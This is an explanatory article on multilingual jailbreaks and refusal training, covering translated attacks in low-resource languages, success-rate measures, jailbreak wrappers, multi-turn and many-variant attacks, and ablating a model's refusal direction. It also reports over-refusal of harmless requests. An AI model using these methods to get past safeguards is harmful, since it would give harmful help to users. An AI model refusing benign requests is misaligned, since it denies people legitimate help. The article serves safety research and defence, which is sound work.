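# Translating red-team attacks into many languages for refusal training

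## Why refusals learned in English failed in other languages

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests, mostly using examples in English. One way to widen the training is to translate harmful requests that testers have already collected in English and train the model to decline the translations too. The case for this rests on a 2023 finding that models that almost never complied with a harmful request in English complied far more often when the same request came in Bengali, Thai or Zulu.

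### Teaching a model to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, in whatever languages that collection contains. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses those it should. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse.

The translation method starts with an attack set, a collection of harmful or adversarial requests. Many of these requests come from red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Developers use attack sets to test and train models.

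The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the steps OpenAI used for GPT-4. Human trainers wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Trainers also ranked alternative answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer, and then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-4 towards answers with high predicted ratings. OpenAI instructed the trainers to favour refusals for certain classes of request.

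An early version of GPT-4 refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it sort answers into proper refusals, evasive refusals, disallowed content and safe help. OpenAI added extra reward for refusing requests it knew to be harmful and for answering requests it knew to be safe. Most of the requests came from users' traffic, and others came from red teamers and models. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into similar but harmless ones, called benign twins, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell the two apart.

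Two rates describe how well refusal training has worked. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful help, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Developers have to watch both, because a model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But it added in a footnote that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view. It had some evidence that they generalized to other languages but had not tested this robustly.

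### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text is available. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted the world's languages into six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted each language's Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for raw text, and its entries in two catalogues of labelled datasets. The bottom class holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with virtually no text to train on. The top class holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese.

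Later safety researchers combined the six classes into three groups. In the first GPT-4 experiment, the three lowest classes counted as low-resource, the next as mid-resource and the top two as high-resource. The researchers who ran that experiment estimated that low-resource languages have 1.2 billion speakers, but the same three classes add up to about 2.3 billion in the table by Joshi and colleagues.

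### The 2023 experiments

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions in English, into 12 languages, four from each resource group. They sent the translations, without any clever wording around them, to GPT-4-0613, the latest stable version at the time, and translated its answers back into English.

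The researchers then labelled every answer by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the answer stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it. They counted an answer as a refusal if GPT-4 declined or said it did not understand the language. They labelled everything else unclear, including nonsense, misreadings and answers that only described a harmful word.

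Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded for 0.96% of requests in English (5 of 520), 53.08% in Zulu and 43.08% in Scots Gaelic. Hmong (28.85%) and Guarani (15.96%) had lower rates than Zulu and Scots Gaelic because about two thirds of GPT-4's answers in each were unclear, not because it refused. It refused under 5% of the Hmong requests. Often it named the language or translated the request into English instead of acting on it.

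The figure people usually quote from this experiment, 79%, combines results from four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues assumed an attacker could try a request in all four, so they counted it as a success if any attempt got through. By that measure, 79.04% of requests succeeded, while the success rates for the individual languages averaged about 35%. The combined rate was 21.92% for the mid-resource languages and 10.96% for the high-resource ones. The gap between low-resource languages and the others appears on either measure, but combined rates should not be compared with single-language rates. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) repeat the 79% without mentioning that it combines four languages.

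Answers that count as successes under these rules also vary widely in quality. One popular English jailbreak prompt, a text that users paste before a request to get around refusals, succeeded on 55.77% of the same 520 requests, close to the Zulu figure. But the answers it produced were more detailed than those in the low-resource languages, which Yong and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 writing better English.

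Machine translation into a language like Hmong is an obvious weak point in this design. In concurrent work, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) addressed it by hiring native speakers. They first ran a pilot in which they used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages, then tested them on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo-0613). The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages (those making up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages) to 55% in low-resource ones (less than 0.1%).

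For the main experiment they built MultiJail, which combines those 15 prompts with 300 more from a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic had released. The 315 prompts cover 18 kinds of harm, and each appears in English and nine other languages, for a total of 3,150. The other languages are Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource); Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource); and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). Native speakers translated the prompts, and a separate group of native speakers checked a random subset, with a target pass rate above 97%. Because every request appears in all ten languages, a difference in results between two languages cannot come from a difference in what the testers asked.

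Deng and colleagues translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid. In the pilot, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with those of human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and to an average of 10.19% across the other nine languages. Bengali was worst at 28.25%, followed by Thai at 18.10%. GPT-4 did better, with 0.95% in English and an average of 5.96% in the other languages, but its average for low-resource languages (10.16%) was still nearly three times its average for high-resource languages (3.60%). The prompts contained no jailbreak text, so a person might get similar answers just by typing a harmful question in their own language. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers.

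Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but with different requests and translation methods. The table shows their attack success rates side by side for every language that both teams tested, and also includes the low-resource languages that only one team tested.

| Language | Yong and colleagues (AdvBench, machine translation) | Deng and colleagues (MultiJail, human translation) |
|---|---|---|
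| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |
| Swahili | not tested | 6.35% |
| Javanese | not tested | 11.43% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | not tested |
| Hmong | 28.85% | not tested |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | not tested |
| Zulu | 53.08% | not tested |

Teams that tested the same languages found rates of harmful answers within about two percentage points of each other, except in Thai. The highest rates all come from languages that only one team tested. Scarcity of text also predicts these rates less well than the group averages suggest. Joshi and colleagues place Zulu and Swahili in the same class, but GPT-4 answered harmfully about eight times as often in one as in the other. Some of that difference may come from the different requests, but probably not much, since the results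 agree so closely in other languages.

Deng and colleagues also report a figure of about 79%, which readers can easily confuse with the earlier one. GPT-4 reached 79.05% when the attacker added an English jailbreak prompt to each request and could pick whichever language worked best. With the same prompt, GPT-4's rate in English alone was 28.25%, so the 79.05% reflects the jailbreak at least as much as the language. Without the jailbreak prompt, picking the best language gave 27.30%.

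### Capability without safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had offered an explanation a few months earlier in *Jailbroken*, which argued that safety training fails in two ways. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities ...". This happens because pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that the refusal examples don't cover.

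Languages fit this description. Pretraining includes some Zulu, enough for GPT-4 to understand a request and write a usable answer. If the refusal examples are mostly English, the model has had no direct training in declining Zulu requests. When pretraining includes even less of a language, as seems to be the case for Hmong, the model mostly fails to give a sensible answer. This also protects against harm, but only by accident. Llama 2-chat, an open model from Meta that Deng and colleagues also tested, gave unsafe answers to 1.27% of the Bengali prompts and invalid ones to 40.63%.

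Protection of this sort disappears as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that accuracy on a Hausa version of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% for GPT-4o. A model that can answer science questions in Hausa can presumably answer harmful ones as well. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling up would not solve the problem by itself, and could worsen it unless developers extended safety training to match.

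The 2023 experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Yong and colleagues said they had shown how translated requests get through but not why, since OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training data. Another explanation is that poor translation makes the request so unclear that the model fails to recognize it as harmful. This surely happens; GPT-4 sometimes mistook a computer "script" for a theatre script. But an unclear request tends to produce an unclear answer rather than a harmful one. And when Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%, so poor translation can explain at most a small part of the gap.

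SeaLLM-v2, a model fine-tuned for Southeast Asian languages, provides more direct support. Its unsafe rate on MultiJail was 4.44% in Thai, 2.86% in Vietnamese and 6.03% in Javanese, lower than ChatGPT or GPT-4 in all three. The rate was much higher in languages it was not specialized for, at 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili. Its training in the three Southeast Asian languages included much besides refusals, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety data. But it suggests that training in a language improves safety in that language and may not help much in others.

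### How English the research was

Safety researchers had paid little attention to languages other than English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28% that were off-topic, and recorded which languages the rest studied. Among the 2024 papers, 118 covered only English and 35 covered any other language. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

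The survey covers only the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, because its researchers expected more linguistic variety there than at general machine-learning conferences. If they were right, the wider field focuses even more on English. Developers showed a similar focus on English. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, Yong and colleagues found that 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red teaming in several languages.

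### From diagnosis to remedy

If refusals fail in a language because the training data didn't include it, the natural remedy is to add it. Writing new attack sets in dozens of languages would be slow and expensive, but good English sets already exist and are cheap to translate. At the Google price that Yong and colleagues quoted, two cents per thousand characters, translating all of AdvBench costs about a dollar per language. Deng and colleagues tried a small version of this remedy straight away, fine-tuning ChatGPT on safety examples that ChatGPT itself had translated.

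The models in these experiments are now old, and reports on newer ones conflict. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that plain translation no longer got harmful requests past models such as GPT-4o-mini. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models still refused harmful requests less often in languages with fewer resources.

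Whether translating attack sets is worth the trouble depends on three things:

- Does fine-tuning on translated attacks close the gap, and does it do so without raising over-refusal? Neither AdvBench nor MultiJail contains harmless requests, so the 2023 attack success rates leave the second half of this open.
- How much do the quality of the translation and its fit to the local culture matter? Yong and colleagues warned in 2025 that machine translation often loses harms specific to a culture.
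- Would refusals have carried over anyway? GPT-4 refused 99% of the AdvBench requests in Italian, slightly more than in English. OpenAI has not published how much Italian its safety data held, but if the answer is very little, then for some languages translated attacks would add almost nothing.

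## Measuring the gap language by language

A developer who plans to add translated attacks to refusal training first needs to know where the model's refusals fail. Researchers usually report this as a refusal gap, the attack success rate in another language minus the rate in English for the same requests. In 2023, GPT-4's attack success rate was 53.08% in Zulu and 0.96% in English, a gap of about 52 percentage points. Measuring the gap takes only a few steps, but testers carry them out differently, and for some models those differences turn a positive gap into a negative one.

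### The procedure

The tests follow roughly the same five steps:

1. Fix a set of seed prompts, the original English requests from which the translations come.
2. Translate every seed into every language under test.
3. Send the translations and the English seeds to the model with the same settings, and collect the answers.
4. Label each answer as harmful, refused or irrelevant.
5. Work out the rates for each language and compare them with the English rates on the same seeds.

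Each seed prompt has to be harmful on its own. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) builds MSafeTemp, a test set in 60 languages, from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. MSafeTemp keeps HarmBench's 200 standard requests and drops the copyright requests and those that depend on an accompanying text, because the prompt alone does not define the harm in those cases.

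A developer who will later train on translated attacks also has to keep the test seeds out of the training data in every language. Otherwise the model could be trained on the Thai version of a request and tested on the Hindi version. Neuwinger and colleagues took 2,500 more seeds from another public collection, WildGuardMix, and assigned 2,000 to training and 500 to testing. They kept every translation and rewording of a seed in the same set.

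Results for single languages are more useful than group averages, partly because researchers group languages differently. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) counts Turkish as high-resource, while *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) counts it as medium-resource. Arabic is medium-resource in the 2025 paper but was high-resource in the first GPT-4 experiment.

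### What to do with irrelevant answers

Because the attack success rate divides harmful answers by all answers, nonsense pulls it down, as it did for GPT-4 in Hmong. Shen and colleagues separate the two effects with a pair of rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all

An answer counts as "harmless" here if the model recognizes the harmful intent and refuses. The harmful rate therefore measures how often the model helps when it has understood the request, and the following rate measures how often it understands. The attack success rate is the product of the two.

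The labels Yong and colleagues gave GPT-4's answers in 2023 show how much this matters. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages of 520 requests, and the last two columns apply the formulas to those counts.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Attack success rate | Harmful rate | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 276 | 89 | 155 | 53.08% | 75.6% | 70.2% |
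| Scots Gaelic | 224 | 235 | 61 | 43.08% | 48.8% | 88.3% |
| Hmong | 150 | 24 | 346 | 28.85% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Guarani | 83 | 95 | 342 | 15.96% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Bengali | 69 | 420 | 31 | 13.27% | 14.1% | 94.0% |
| English | 5 | 515 | 0 | 0.96% | 1.0% | 100% |

For Zulu, the harmful rate is 276 / (276 + 89), or about 76%. For Hmong, it is 150 / (150 + 24), or about 86%. Zulu is therefore worse than Hmong by attack success rate but better by harmful rate. Scots Gaelic and Guarani are 27 points apart in attack success rate but have almost the same harmful rate.

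The attack success rate estimates what someone who sends the request will get, so it is the better guide to current risk. The harmful rate is closer to what refusal training can change, and it gives some warning of what will happen when the model's Hmong improves. But it rests on fewer answers (174 for Hmong against 365 for Zulu), and they are not a random sample, since the requests GPT-4 understood may differ from the rest. It also depends on how testers classify answers. Yong and colleagues counted "I don't understand this language" as a refusal, whereas Shen and colleagues would probably have called it irrelevant, which would raise the harmful rate.

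Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4, using AdvBench prompts translated with NLLB, Meta's open translation model. In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and the following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and the following rate from 65% in Kamba to 82% in Armenian. The paper's introduction gives 35% and 80% for the low-resource group, but the figures in its table average 30% and 74%.

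They also tested the base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training. Its harmful rate was nearly the same in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). Its following rates were 33.0% and 24.8%. Multiplying the averages gives attack success rates of roughly 26% and 20%, which would make the low-resource languages look slightly safer. A small gap is therefore no evidence of safety unless the English rate is also low, and a lower rate in low-resource languages may only mean that the model understood less.

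### Open models in 2026

The broadest recent measurement is the MSafeTemp panel, in which Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on about 174,000 harmful prompts each. To make the prompts, a language model replaced the harmful phrases in each HarmBench request with labelled blanks, translated the remaining text and then filled the blanks in the target language. Each request has up to 15 variants per language, which combine several wordings with several sets of fillers.

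The same method produces matching benign prompts when given harmless fillers, so the panel also measures over-refusal. An automated judge labelled the answers. On a sample, it was stricter about harm than two other judge models.

| Model | English seeds | English variants | Translated variants | Benign twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
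| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the over-refusal rate.

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest case of the pattern from 2023. It refused all 200 English requests but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated variants. Testing only in English would have placed it among the safest models in the panel.

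Meta's Llama goes the other way, from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. But about two thirds of that drop has nothing to do with language. The English variants, which went through the same blanks and fillers without any translation, already bring the rate down to 8.0%. The English seeds are also few. With 200 requests, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for Llama's 13.0% runs from 8.5% to 18.0%. For Gemma and Apertus-8B the intervals for English and translated prompts overlap heavily, so the HarmBench results do not settle whether either has a gap. (The published interval for Olmo's English score is 0% to 0%, because resampling a set with no failures can't produce one. By the usual rule of thumb, zero failures in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.)

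Averages over 60 languages also hide differences in attack success rate between languages. Apertus-v1.5-8B, a Swiss model, averages 1.9% but reached 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa. Qwen3.5-27B averages 0.4%, and its highest rate was 1.2%, in Zulu. Olmo's rate was 2.4% in French, 24.4% in Greek and 25.8% in Albanian. It was only 7.8% in Amharic, though the model may simply be less coherent there. The researchers counted garbled answers as answers on this part of the test, so these figures are not harmful rates.

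### Refusing less, or refusing better

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has almost no refusal gap, but it refused about 32% of the benign twins. The rate was high in every language, from 17.4% in Amharic to 38.9% in Japanese. Its low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that it can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

In Llama and Olmo the two errors vary by language, and they tend to move in opposite directions:

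| Language | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: benign refused | Olmo: harmful answered | Olmo: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Spanish | 0.5% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Albanian | 4.0% | 10.1% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 1.2% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% | 16.8% | 1.7% |

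Llama answered almost no harmful requests in Dutch, but it also refused more than a quarter of the harmless ones. In Yoruba it refused almost no harmless requests but answered 16% of the harmful ones. This suggests that the languages differ mainly in how readily Llama refuses any request, and less in how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, adding only harmful Dutch prompts to Llama's training would make it refuse even more harmless Dutch requests, which is already the larger of its two problems in Dutch.

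The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high. Neuwinger and colleagues asked fluent speakers with safety experience to check 600 labels in 11 languages. The reviewers accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They often rejected a "benign" label because the softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them, so refusing it is not clearly a mistake. This affects the rates themselves more than the comparison between models, which were all tested on the same twins.

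### The gap depends on the requests

HarmBench requests are short and direct. The 500 test seeds from WildGuardMix are longer, and many wrap the request in a story or a role. On these, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% across 43 other languages, so it has a gap on elaborate requests that it did not have on plain ones. Apertus-70B went from 3.2% to 14.2% and Olmo from 2.8% to 10.7%. Qwen stayed at 0.3%, but it refused 17.0% of the benign twins, compared with 3.5% on HarmBench.

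The WildGuardMix rates also use a different denominator. The researchers first excluded answers that looped, were empty or only echoed the prompt, which raises the harmful rate. For Apertus-70B, this removed about 15% of the answers, including most of those in Amharic. Its scores on the two sets are therefore not strictly comparable, although both show a gap.

Jailbreak prompts affect some models more than others. The researchers translated HarmBench requests into 58 languages, adapted them to local culture, and wrapped them in ready-made jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate for Apertus-v1.5-8B rose from about 2% without the wrapping to 24.6% with it. Llama reached 10.3%, and Qwen stayed below 0.1% but refused 31.1% of the wrapped harmless prompts.

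The measured gap also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, as the 79% figure from 2023 did. Each HarmBench request has roughly 870 variants across languages, wordings and fillers. Any single variant got a harmful answer from Qwen only 0.4% of the time, but at least one variant worked for 42% of the requests that Qwen refused in English. That share was 100% for Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B. An attacker with a script can make hundreds of attempts, so the cumulative rate matters as well as the rate per attempt.

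### One model family, two results

Atil and colleagues tested six models on the same 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages. Their Llama 70B was version 3.1, slightly older than the one in the MSafeTemp panel. The two teams' attack success rates for Llama in English are almost identical, at 13.5% and 13.0%. Over the eight other languages that both teams covered, the rate averages about 21% for Atil and colleagues and about 7% in the MSafeTemp panel, so Llama appears less safe outside English in the first set of results and safer in the second.

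The model version, the different judges and the rewording, which had already lowered Llama's English rate to 8.0%, could each explain some of this. Neither paper separates these causes, but the two do agree on the order of the languages. In both, Spanish is the safest of the eight and Bengali the least safe, and Korean, Turkish and Swahili are less safe than German, Chinese and Arabic. The order may be enough for a developer deciding which languages to work on. A claim about the size of the gap would need the same wording, judge and model on both sides of the comparison.

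Smaller open models had much larger gaps in tests by Atil and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.0% in English to 54.0% in Bengali, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 2.0% in English to 39.5% in Swahili. If anything, these rates are underestimates. Atil and colleagues say they discard invalid answers, but every HarmBench rate they report is a multiple of 0.5%, or one request in 200, so the invalid answers must still be in the denominator, where they count as safe.

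### Commercial models

The gap on plain requests had nearly closed for the two commercial models in the same study. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of the HarmBench requests in English and to between 3.0% and 8.0% in the other nine languages. Claude Sonnet 4's rate ranged from 1.5% in Bengali to 6.0% in English and Swahili. On AdvBench, the set behind the 2023 result, GPT-4o's rate stayed under 1% in all ten languages. GPT-4o also judged the answers in this study, including its own, but native speakers checked a sample in nine of the languages and mostly agreed with its labels.

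The gap came back when Atil and colleagues added a published jailbreak prompt that its inventors had tuned against GPT-4o. With it, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 15.0% of requests in English and 82.0% in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but did so for 47.5% of requests in Swahili, 45.0% in Chinese and 44.0% in Turkish. Chinese has plenty of text, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. A second jailbreak, which restates the request as a logical formula, worked about as well in English as in the other languages. With that one, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 61.0% of requests in English and between 44.0% and 65.0% in the other languages.

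Marx and Dunaiski, in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found a similar split between single requests and longer conversations. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. On single requests from MultiJail, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

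That is good evidence of progress since 2023 but weak evidence that no gap remains. To filter out bad translations, the researchers translated each prompt back into English and kept only those that scored well above average for similarity to the original. Only 47 prompts remained, so DeepSeek's 17.4% in Zulu is about eight answers. Every model still had its lowest harmful rate in English. A statistical test across languages gave p = 0.089, which with so few prompts does not rule out a gap of several points. The paper also compares its results with a supposed 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. That can't be the rate for plain requests, since ChatGPT's worst language on MultiJail was Bengali, at 28.25%.

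Multi-turn conversations were far more effective. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model in English, translated them automatically and replayed them message by message. The average success rate was 72.73% in English, 69.35% in Afrikaans, 62.34% in Swahili, 49.09% in Zulu and 45.71% in Xhosa. The refusal gap is negative in every language. Zulu and Xhosa also produced more gibberish and unrelated answers, so much of their apparent safety comes from a low following rate.

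The researchers then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation with the model themselves, adapting to its replies. Success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa, 13 in Zulu and 20 in Afrikaans, and the paper concludes that translation quality is the critical factor. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. A person who can react to the model's answers is a better attacker than a fixed script in any language, and the experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the effect of better translations.

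These two studies tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The developers have since released stronger models, so the results are a poor guide to how commercial models in late 2026 behave in any particular language.

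## How far refusals carry over without translated data

A gap in refusal rates between languages shows where a model's refusals fail, but the decision to translate attacks also depends on why they fail. If the model can barely follow requests in a language, for example, it would be premature to teach it to refuse harmful ones.

### An earlier success with toxicity

One of the cleanest experiments with English-only training data concerned toxic language, not refusals. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tuned models that had no safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another for the same prompt. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

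Li and colleagues then sampled 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because training updated under 2% of those models' parameters.

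They also found a plausible reason for the transfer. Of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, 36 promoted toxic words, some of them in several languages. Turning those 36 down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training likewise made these neurons less active in every language.

Earlier researchers had found little transfer of this kind for refusals, even into Chinese. Refusal probably transfers less well because the model has to work out what the request is for, recognize the harm and switch from helping to declining, whereas it can become less toxic just by avoiding certain kinds of words, without judging what the user wants. The choice of languages may also explain part of the contrast. The 17 languages in the toxicity experiment were all high- or mid-resource, because the automatic toxicity scorer covered no others, so the experiment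 doesn't show what would have happened in a low-resource language such as Zulu.

### Three ways for a refusal to fail

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it declines in English, there are three possible causes:

1. The model does not understand the request.
2. It understands the request but does not recognize it as harmful.
3. It recognizes the harm, but this does not trigger a refusal.

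Translated attacks could plausibly help a model that fails to recognize harmful requests in a language, or one that recognizes them but does not refuse. They can do much less for a model that does not understand the language. Such a model probably needs more ordinary text in that language first.

Testers can check whether a model understands a request by asking it what the request is for. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The models also gave harmful answers less often in those languages, at 52.7% on average against 64.3% in English. The drop came from requests the models had not understood, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. On requests they had understood,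 the rate was about the same as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). The models identified goals and answered requests in separate outputs, so these results show only an association between understanding and harmful answers.

Discarding every request that a model misunderstood does not fully solve the problem, because translation itself affects which requests a model can recover. The filter therefore leaves a different set of requests from the one the tester began with. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment with prompts whose parts were in different languages. Keeping only the requests that Gemini could recover changed the estimated effect from 5.3 percentage points to 4.6 for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. The filtered result is useful as a secondary check but is a poor main measure.

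A model that doesn't recognize harm is harder to tell apart from one that recognizes it but doesn't refuse, because both give the same harmful answer. Researchers therefore look at what happens inside the model.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers record these for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, usually at the end of the prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

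r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. There is one candidate for each layer and position, and researchers keep the one whose removal weakens refusals most. They can then change the model's activations x while it runs. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length 1, the two changes are:

- removing the direction: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂
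- adding the direction: x′ = x + α r̂, where α sets the strength

If x were (3, 1) and r̂ were (1, 0), removal would give (0, 1), deleting the part of x along r̂ and leaving the rest unchanged.

If removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. If adding the direction makes the model refuse, the direction is enough to trigger a refusal. Neither test shows that the model recognized harm, since adding the direction can also make a model decline harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues showed with English prompts in 2024.

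Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They built the PolyRefuse dataset by translating English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. By "safety-aligned" they meant languages in which a model already refuses reliably. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with at most 7.9% of harmful requests in 13 of the 14 languages, but with 56.6% in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

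Removing the English refusal direction made every model tested comply far more often in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also worked, with compliance close to or above 90% across the safety-aligned languages. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, though in Yoruba it only fell from 58% to 28%. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel.

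This is good evidence that a model has one refusal mechanism for all languages. It is weaker evidence that English training protects other languages, because the researchers tested finished models, whose developers may have included other languages in the refusal training. Removal also reveals little about a language in which the model rarely refuses, because it can only destroy refusals that already exist.

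Wang and colleagues blamed the remaining failures on poor recognition, because activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for distinct clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But Llama complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so on these figures the score is a poor guide to where refusals fail.

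### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

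With compliance at 92%, removing a direction can hardly raise it further. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing the rise by the room left for one:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Δ is the share of the remaining refusals that disappear. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, so Δ is 9.8 / 12.1, or about 81%. The table gives Δ for every pair, partly calculated from the published compliance rates.

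| Direction taken from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 26% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

The English refusal direction worked in every language tested, and the Belarusian one worked in nearly all of them. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from poorly aligned languages do not reliably change refusals in any language.

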